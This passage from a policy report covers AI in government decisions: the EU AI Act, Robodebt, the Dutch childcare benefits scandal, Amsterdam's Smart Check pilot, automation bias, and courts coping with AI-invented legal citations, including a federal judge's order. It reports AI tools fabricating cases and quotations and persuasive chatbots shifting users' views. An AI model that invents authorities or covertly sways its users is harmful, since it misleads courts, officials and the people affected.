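Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, may be more influential than AI used in shopping or entertainment. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. A companion talks to the same person every day, and someone attached to it can't switch to a competitor as easily as a film viewer can. Their greater influence is an inference, because none of the experiments involved companions. China's rules on human-like AI services,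 which took effect in July 2026, already cover such products.

### Function or sector?

Many government uses of AI are about as harmless as a film recommendation. NCPERS, an American association of public pension funds, found that pension systems use AI most for communicating with members, customer service and administrative tasks. *Where AI Fits, and Where It Doesn't* recommends AI for jobs such as checking whether an application is complete, because a reviewer can correct a mistake before the decision is final. In Cook County, Illinois, software compares aerial photographs with permit records to find buildings without permits, and a person decides whether to act.

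The same AI tool can do little harm in one office and serious harm in another. If a translation tool gets a library's opening hours wrong, a few people turn up at the wrong time. But a wrong date in an asylum interview can make a truthful account look inconsistent, and an official may refuse protection because of it. Even scheduling software can cause someone to lose a case by sending the hearing notice to an old address. The risk depends on what a wrong output would lead to and whether anyone is likely to notice the error in time.

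This is a reason to sort systems by function rather than by sector. A bank's mortgage score deserves more scrutiny than the tax office's appointment calendar, even though the bank is private. The sector still matters for remedies. A customer treated badly by one bank can try another, but there is only one tax office, so people it treats badly need an appeal and a court. It also follows that the state's duties should apply to a contractor's algorithm whenever the state relies on it to decide, as West Virginia did.

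### How the EU AI Act draws the line

The AI Act mostly follows function. It sorts systems by their intended purpose into four groups:

- Prohibited uses include harmful manipulation and social scoring, in which people suffer unjustified treatment because of their past behaviour or character. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments passed this year add systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.
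- High-risk uses carry duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, which start in December 2027 at the earliest. They include safety components of products and a list of sensitive purposes, among them hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.
- Transparency duties apply to chatbots, which have to make clear that they are machines, and to deepfakes, which need a label.
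- Minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties under the Act.

The EU's AI Act classifies both the systems a private bank uses to score borrowers and those a welfare office uses to assess claimants as high-risk. In court, software that helps a judge interpret the law is high-risk, but software that removes names from published rulings is not. For elections, the high-risk group includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not tools that only organise a campaign's logistics.

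Intended purpose is a weak test for general-purpose products. A chatbot that a campaign builds to win votes is high-risk, but one that shifts its users' political views while helping them with something else mainly has to disclose that it is a machine. Disclosure may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

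The list also leaves out drafting laws, although a wrong definition in a statute can affect everyone the statute covers. A listed system can avoid the high-risk duties if it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. That exemption makes sense for a completeness check, but the provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies, and a "preparatory" score may effectively decide a case if officials nearly always accept it.

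This year's amendments contain a better test, though only for products. According to Orrick, software that just makes a product more convenient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. A similar test would suit government decisions, based on what a failure would do to someone's income or liberty.

### Where the public draws the line

General survey questions about AI are of little help here. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of people worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier, but someone can like using a chatbot and still not want AI to decide parole cases.

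Surveys about particular decisions suggest that Americans care more about whether AI makes the decision than about whether the decision is public or private. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults on parole, hiring, lending, university places and who gets medical treatment first. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised, and about half (45% to 54%) would keep it out entirely. More people would let it assist, 34% in hiring and 26% in parole. That eight-point gap between a mostly private decision and a public one is smaller than the drop from assisting to deciding in either case. The researchers weighted an online sample that wasn't random, so small differences may not mean much.

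Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked a random sample of 5,023 adults about AI's role in ten areas. Most accepted at least a small role for it in forecasting the weather (74%), searching for fraud in benefits claims (70%) and identifying suspects in a crime (61%). Only 33% accepted one in choosing jurors and 27% in decisions about how to govern the country, where 60% wanted AI to play no role. But even more people wanted no role for AI in judging whether two people could fall in love (66%) or in advising people about their faith in God (73%), neither of which involves state power. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found a similar pattern. People tend to support AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it seems to replace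 judgement or threaten rights.

People don't expect AI to do more damage in government than elsewhere. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what Americans expect from AI over the next ten years in 13 areas. The share expecting a positive effect minus the share expecting a negative one was −7 points for the effectiveness of government services, compared with −39 for the accuracy of online news and −50 for children's safety online. But effectiveness doesn't capture every harm, since a service can become faster for most people while wrongly cutting off a few. The milder forecast also doesn't reflect much trust in the government as a regulator. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

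The 70% support for fraud searches in benefits claims may be less solid than it looks, because a search sounds like assistance. That description is accurate if an investigator examines each flagged claim before anyone loses money. But if the office suspends payments as soon as the software flags a claim, the software is making a final decision without supervision, which fewer than one in ten people would accept for a loan.

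## What happened when officials relied on automated decisions, and did human checks help?

When software flags a welfare claim as suspicious, the harm depends mostly on what officials do next. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials often treated the suspicion as proof and demanded money from people who owed little or nothing. Amsterdam later built a system meant to be fairer, tested it on real applicants and abandoned it within a year.

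### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for finding and recovering overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services piloted it in 2015 and introduced it in full in September 2016. The law sets income support fortnight by fortnight, so someone who earns well in March and nothing in April should get the full payment in April. But the tax office had only employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year.

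A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the software compared the employers' totals with the income recipients had declared, and the department told recipients to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. In any fortnight when the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the department claimed an overpayment.

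To see how this creates a false debt, take a woman who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and spends the other half on benefits. Suppose that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, that recipients can earn $150 before it falls, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She truthfully reports no income for 13 fortnights and gets $600 for each. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averaging turns into $1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had no job. With that income she would have lost 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 of benefit each time, so

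false debt = 13 × $425 = $5,525

The department also added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to $6,077.50. She owes nothing.

Averaging would have been harmless if she had earned a steady $1,000 all year. But Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, found that almost nobody on benefits who had earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The method therefore harmed people with irregular work, which the benefit system otherwise tried to encourage. For example, the Working Credit lets people keep more of their benefit when they take on such work, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains.

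Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online, although its 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% made contact. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

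The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The inquiry found that the scheme caused at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

Many people noticed the error, some before the scheme began. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging. In December 2016, the national body for welfare charities explained the inaccuracies to the responsible minister. Tribunal members hearing appeals overturned debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal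 didn't publish those decisions.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it raised accurate debts. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The department stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, only after two court cases and an opinion from the government's own Solicitor-General.

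Stopping the error took more than four years from the first pilots, and almost three from when newspapers were full of reports of false debts. Putting it right has taken much longer. In May 2020, the government announced refunds of A$746 million to some 381,000 people. In June 2026, a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation to be shared by about 125,000 claimants, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who chose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the full launch.

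### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned from past cases and that nationality was one of its inputs. An official then had to review the high-scoring applications by hand, but wasn't told why they had scored high. An official who knows only that a family's application scored high can search the file for confirmation, but can't check whether the score had a sensible basis.

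Low-income families also tended to get high scores. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports, citing the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores went to households with incomes below €20,000. This may be partly innocent, because poorer parents get more childcare benefit, so mistakes in their applications can involve more money. But these families were also the least able to cope if the payments stopped.

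Officials used the model only to choose whom to examine. They did most of the damage afterwards, partly by interpreting the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Under that rule, missing receipts would have ruined some families even if the model had been perfectly unbiased.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. It became so large that officials treated suspected cases as proven, and some people lost benefits on the day they were first entered into the system, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that being on the list raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefit. A suspicion could therefore raise the score, and so prompt another check, without anyone learning anything new about the family.

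DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) reports that a daycare centre in Almere and a childminding agency in Eindhoven alerted the privacy regulator. They could see a pattern across many families that a parent with only her own letter could not. The regulator later found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. According to *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, the authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people.

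A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 put the number of wrongly accused parents in the tens of thousands and concluded that the state had been "blind to people", according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A common estimate is nearly 35,000 parents over six years. The true number is still hard to establish, more than five years after the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 people who weren't really victims received €30,000 or more each, a total of at least €600 million.

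Using risk scores doesn't always turn out this way. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) examined a fairly simple model that the same authority used to check claims for VAT refunds. The share of selected returns in which inspectors found errors doubled, from 17% to 34%. Inspectors still found no error in about two in three selected returns, so selection alone did not prove a mistake.

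### Smart Check

Amsterdam officials knew this history when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city's welfare caseworkers read new applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing in more than half of them. Officials hoped that software could better choose which applications to investigate. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw obtained several versions of the model and its results, and describe them in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

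Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Its developers trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs. They defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, even though nationality wasn't an input. The developers then gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whose files had contained errors. Afterward, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

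The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications, which caseworkers also reviewed. According to its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023, and an employee checked the files that the software flagged. The earlier improvement disappeared during the pilot. Smart Check flagged more people than the city had hoped, was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Some of this reversal may be due to chance, because each group had few flagged applications. But the city couldn't show that the model was fair, and the alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023.

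A council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected a year and a half earlier, partly on the grounds that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. With so little fraud, even a respectable model would produce mostly false flags. If a model caught 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones, then among 1,000 applications it would flag 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and 97 of the 970 honest ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. Officials who believed the flags would be wrong most of the time, and the software would be of no use to those who learned to ignore them.

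Smart Check led to at most some unnecessary investigations, and correction took about eight months. The city estimated the cost at €535,000, including a consultant's contract. Its main advantage over the Australian department was comparing the software with its own caseworkers before relying on it. The comparison also showed that caseworkers too had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city went back to those caseworkers when it dropped Smart Check, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

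### Do these lessons apply to today's models?

Robodebt and the Dutch model were much simpler than today's language models. The central step in Robodebt was simple division, and the Dutch model produced a number. But the most harmful decisions had little to do with the technology. Officials made claimants disprove the computer's result, gave neither claimants nor reviewers the reasons for it, and expanded the system before testing it properly. Officials could do the same with a language model.

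A language model's mistakes would in one respect be harder to correct. Averaging made the same mistake every time, so once the Australian government gave in, it could search its records for every averaged debt. A language model may treat two nearly identical files differently, and an agency that hasn't kept each input, output and model version may never find everyone it wronged. An official who sees only a score of 87 has reason to ask why, but a language model can also write a fluent paragraph of reasons, which the official may accept without noticing that it gets the file wrong.

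A model that reads payslips and letters could also help by detecting that someone lost her job in December, which Robodebt's averaging did not account for. An agency could use it to look for reasons why a debt might be false, which is part of the work that compliance officers used to do.

### What experiments show about human review

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It is less clear how much automation bias affects professionals at their own jobs. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias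 and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by rushing, for tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), one of the clearest experiments on experts, nevertheless found a large effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, who read such images for a living, misclassified more than half of them when the suggestion was wrong.

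Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed at least 20 hours of AI training. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. No group worked without advice, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice, and the gap probably overstates how far the errors misled the doctors.

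The best evidence on officials themselves looks more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave Dutch participants a prediction about people they had to judge, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a replication with 1,345 civil servants found the same. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, but the civil servants did not, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary.

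This shows that officials don't trust a machine more than a colleague, but not that they can spot when either is wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measures the bias in parole decisions by how often participants agree with the AI, but agreement is only a problem when the AI is wrong. All these experiments were also short, and an official who has approved correct recommendations for six months may be less alert than a volunteer in an hour-long study.

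### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have had to reject, because an official will supposedly catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

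Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation creates a similar temptation. Because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, agencies have an incentive to put a person at the end of the process, even one who only clicks "approve". Regulators say the person's involvement must be meaningful, but they would have to watch her work to find out whether it is.

Green proposes instead that agencies show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before anyone used it. This seems right for benefits and similar decisions. The objections that it would block useful systems, and that an imperfect reviewer is better than none, have some force for low-stakes tools, where a full approval process would be a greater burden than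 the errors. Amsterdam roughly met Green's demand for evidence, though it told the city council about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Robodebt is a good example of the problem he describes, since the Ombudsman's mistaken approval gave ministers a defence for two more years.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The law names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk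 system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties would have helped the Dutch officials, who didn't know why the model had flagged a family. But the trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness does little to reduce automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the context in which people use a system, which can itself cause the bias. A provider can design a good screen for comparing a recommendation with the evidence, but it can't stop an agency from giving each official too many cases, and the Act doesn't set a maximum.

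The Act also probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. People who lose rent money because of a bad formula need a competent reviewer just as much as those harmed by a neural network.

### When can review work?

Suppose an official has to approve or reject 400 automated benefit decisions in a working day of seven and a half hours. Without breaks, she has 67.5 seconds per file. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can do 37 a day, and the agency would need 11 officials to check all 400. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a human who approves each decision as "in the loop". This official fits that description, but she has time only to read the summary of each file before approving or rejecting it.

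Time is only one requirement. The share of wrong decisions that she corrects is

share corrected = c × d × a

where c is the share of wrong decisions that she has time to examine, d is the chance that she recognises an error when she examines it, and a is the chance that she acts on it. If she can examine every file, recognises 80% of the errors, but overrides the software only half the time because her manager asks her to justify each override, she corrects 40%. Hiring more reviewers won't raise that figure, but changing the manager's rule would.

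She also makes her own mistakes. If 2% of the 400 decisions are wrong, she corrects about three of the eight errors. If she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 392 correct decisions, she adds nearly eight new errors, and the total rises from eight to almost 13. An agency can reduce this risk by giving her only the refusals and cuts to review. With fewer files, she has more time for each, and when she wrongly overturns a decision, the state loses some money but no family loses the benefits it needs for rent.

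To recognise errors, an official needs the original evidence, the reasons for the recommendation, and a way to ask the claimant questions. Robodebt's compliance officers used to phone people and employers, and one call could have cleared up the case of the woman who lost her job. It also helps if, at least in a sample of cases, the official writes down her own view before she sees the software's recommendation, so that it can't influence her.

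Authority means an official can reject the software's decision without being punished. If her targets reward speed, or if she needs a supervisor's signature to override a decision but not to accept it, she will accept more decisions than she should. She also needs the power to pause a whole category of decisions when she keeps seeing the same error. The Australian tribunal had enough authority over individual debts, and its members were often right, but the department could keep making the same mistake in every case that didn't reach them.

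Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. Someone who approves a bad refusal usually never hears about it, especially if the claimant doesn't appeal. An agency can fix this by having a second official recheck a random sample of closed cases from scratch, and by planting files with known errors among the real ones. If a reviewer misses 28 of 40 planted errors, her manager knows the safeguard is failing before any claimant discovers it. The results also have to reach the people who can change the software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a duty on managers to respond.

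## How have courts coped with AI, and can it decide cases well?

An official who reviews benefit decisions by herself may never learn that she approved a bad one. A judge is more likely to learn of a bad ruling, because each side in a lawsuit gains from exposing the other's mistakes and the loser can usually appeal. Courts should therefore be among the quickest public institutions to catch errors that AI introduces. They have caught a great many in lawyers' filings, but one federal judge's own order took 15 months to correct.

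### Invented citations

In common-law countries, lawyers argue from earlier rulings, so an invented ruling can support almost any claim. The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline, in which two New York lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line that appeals courts now quote to lawyers, according to Hicks in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

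Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on false material from generative AI. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reports that the database had passed 2,000 cases by September 2026. On 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Many of these cases ended in a warning, so the total isn't a count of sanctions.

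It is less clear whether the problem is still growing or has levelled off. Legal Reader gives 526 US cases for all of 2025 and 574 for the first half of 2026, and concludes that the problem is accelerating. But few of the 2025 cases came early in the year. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* puts the US figure at 25 in early 2025, 249 in the fourth quarter, and nearly as many in the first quarter of 2026. At the fourth-quarter rate, half a year would bring 498 cases, so the 574 in the first half of 2026 represent an increase of only about 15%.

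| Period | US cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 249 | 2.7 |
| January to June 2026 | 574 | 3.2 |
| 1 July to 10 October 2026 | about 344 | 3.4 |

The last row is 1,492 minus the 574, the 526 and the 48 cases that Langham (2026) lists for 2023 and 2024. The figure is approximate because Charlotin adds some older cases late and won't yet have found all the recent ones. Still, the daily number rose roughly tenfold during 2025 and has risen only slowly since, so "plateau" fairly describes the past year.

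Actual errors could be rising or falling even if the number of recorded cases holds steady. On one Friday in March 2026, six American courts noted fake citations or quotations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026). The blog adds that courts miss many others, or notice them but don't mention them in a searchable ruling. Judges may also tire of the subject and stop writing about it. But lawyers now use AI much more than they did a year ago, so a steady number of cases could mean that the average filing has become more reliable. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so we can't calculate an error rate.

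About 60% of the US entries involve people without a lawyer. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally puts the share at 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. These people often can't afford a lawyer, and a chatbot may be their only help. A fine that makes a law firm more careful could stop a tenant from defending herself at all. Lawyers have less excuse, yet US entries involving them rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026.

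### Why checking is harder than it looks

Anyone can check whether a case exists using a free tool from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit where Hicks works. The tool compares citations with more than 18 million in the project's records. Legal Reader cites the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were false quotations. A lookup tool catches invented citations in a second, but somebody has to read the ruling to catch a misdescribed case, which can take an hour.

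This matters more as the tools improve. Tools that search a legal database before answering invent cases less often, but they can still cite a real case for something the court never held. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Hicks also describes research on AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client had no need to give up. Those briefs can look normal, and the opposing side has no reason to object to the concession.

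Courts have mostly applied duties that already existed. Lawyers were responsible for the accuracy of their filings long before ChatGPT, so judges could fine the first lawyers who filed AI-generated errors without new legislation. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring filers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text. It decided against the requirement in June 2024, but warned that "I used AI" would not be an excuse. The Tenth Circuit has since proposed a human-verification rule, which it plans to apply from January 2027. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

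A certificate won't do much to prevent errors by someone who sincerely believes that the chatbot looked the case up. Penalties for lying afterwards may work better. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, in an opinion by Chief Judge Elrod, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This encourages people to admit errors early, so the errors are corrected sooner. The typical penalty remains small. Vaquill AI reports a median of $3,000 among the US lawyer cases in which a court ordered a payment, although the largest was more than $110,000.

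Courts have adapted reasonably well to AI in the filings they receive. They quickly noticed that some filings cited cases that don't exist, and they already had the power to punish this. The burden falls mainly on judges and opponents, who spend hours looking for those cases.

### The Mississippi order

Courts coped less well when the invented material came from a judge's own office. In 2025, Mississippi banned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and the teaching of certain "divisive concepts" in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June. On 20 July, District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law briefly until the court can hear fuller arguments.

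Arrington, in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (2026), reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants nobody had sued. It quoted phrases that don't appear in the law and relied on declarations from four people the record doesn't mention. It also stated, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

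The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The next day, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version backdated to 20 July and removed the original from public view. He refused to explain what had happened and called the errors "clerical". In August he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the final ruling, and incorporated the corrected order by reference.

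Wingate explained what had happened only after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to ask about AI. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that someone had docketed this early draft before the usual review. He said a second clerk would now review every draft, and staff would print and attach every cited case. These precautions are sensible, but the corrected order still relied on *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeals case that doesn't exist. Printing the cases cited in that order would have exposed the problem. Mississippi journalists had reported it in July, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) noted at the time.

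In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether another judge should take over the case. At the hearing, Rob McDuff, who represented the plaintiffs, conceded that the matter was serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*, 2026). The *Cousins* citation also came up there, 13 months after the newspaper report.

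On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". He objected to the legal reasoning as well as the fabrications, writing that the district court had accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments, and had ignored or misread binding precedent. Smith also pointed out that Wingate had deleted the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. That suggested Wingate would find it hard to set aside his earlier views, which is one ground for reassignment. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the panel also found that an objective observer might question the court's impartiality. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final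 paragraph and wrote separately that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate.

Most of the invented facts disappeared after three days, but the invented case remained uncorrected for 459 days, from 20 July 2025 to 22 October 2026. Even then, the state couldn't enforce the law immediately. In the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs told the Associated Press that the state would have to wait until seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refused one.

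AI isn't responsible for all of that delay. Appeals are slow, and the panel would probably have overturned the injunction for its legal errors even if every citation had been real. Because of the delay, the state went more than a year without a law its legislature had passed, while the teachers could keep teaching as before. But Wingate could have removed one fake citation in an afternoon, without an appeal, once the newspaper report appeared.

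The case also shows that appellate review can depend on record keeping. The appeals judges could examine the original order because the state had attached a copy to a motion, and they wrote that they were "lucky" it had. If both sides had wanted the order to stand, neither would have had much reason to attach a copy.

### Judges who use AI

There have been other cases like Wingate's. Dechert reports that a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two cases that don't exist. Charlotin's database includes a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled in April 2026 because the arbitrator had relied on invented authorities. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a criminal case over fabricated citations and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

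Many judges use AI without any such trouble. In a survey published in 2026, researchers at Northwestern University contacted a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. The survey doesn't show that most federal judges use AI, because judges who are interested in it were probably more likely to reply. If none of the judges who didn't reply used it, the share among all those contacted would be about 13%.

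In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that lets judges and staff experiment with AI but advises against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding a case. But drafting and deciding overlap. If a clerk asks a model to draft an order granting the plaintiffs' request, the model is writing up a decision the judge has already made. If the clerk doesn't specify an outcome and the judge finds the model's draft persuasive, it is hard to say who decided. Judges, like the officials who review benefit claims, are also susceptible to automation bias.

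Parties have little protection here. A lawyer who suspects that a judge relied on AI has to accuse the person who will decide her client's case, and in Mississippi it took a senator's letter to get an answer. Requiring judges to disclose substantial AI drafting would help, as would routinely checking every citation before a court publishes an order. A clerk could do this check with the tools that lawyers already use.

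### Experiments with AI judges

Keeping a model's fabrications out of rulings is a separate problem from whether a model could reach the right ruling. Researchers have begun to test the latter by giving models the same cases as real judges.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, in *Judge AI* (2025), used an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for federal judges. In the original, 31 judges decided a fictional appeal in an international war-crimes case and had 55 minutes to read the briefs and other materials. The researchers randomly varied whether the lower court's ruling fitted the closest precedent or conflicted with it, and whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. Only the precedent should have mattered legally, but it had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. The defendant's portrayal did affect them, though the judges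 never mentioned his character in their written reasons.

Posner and Saran gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done. The researchers then tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked.

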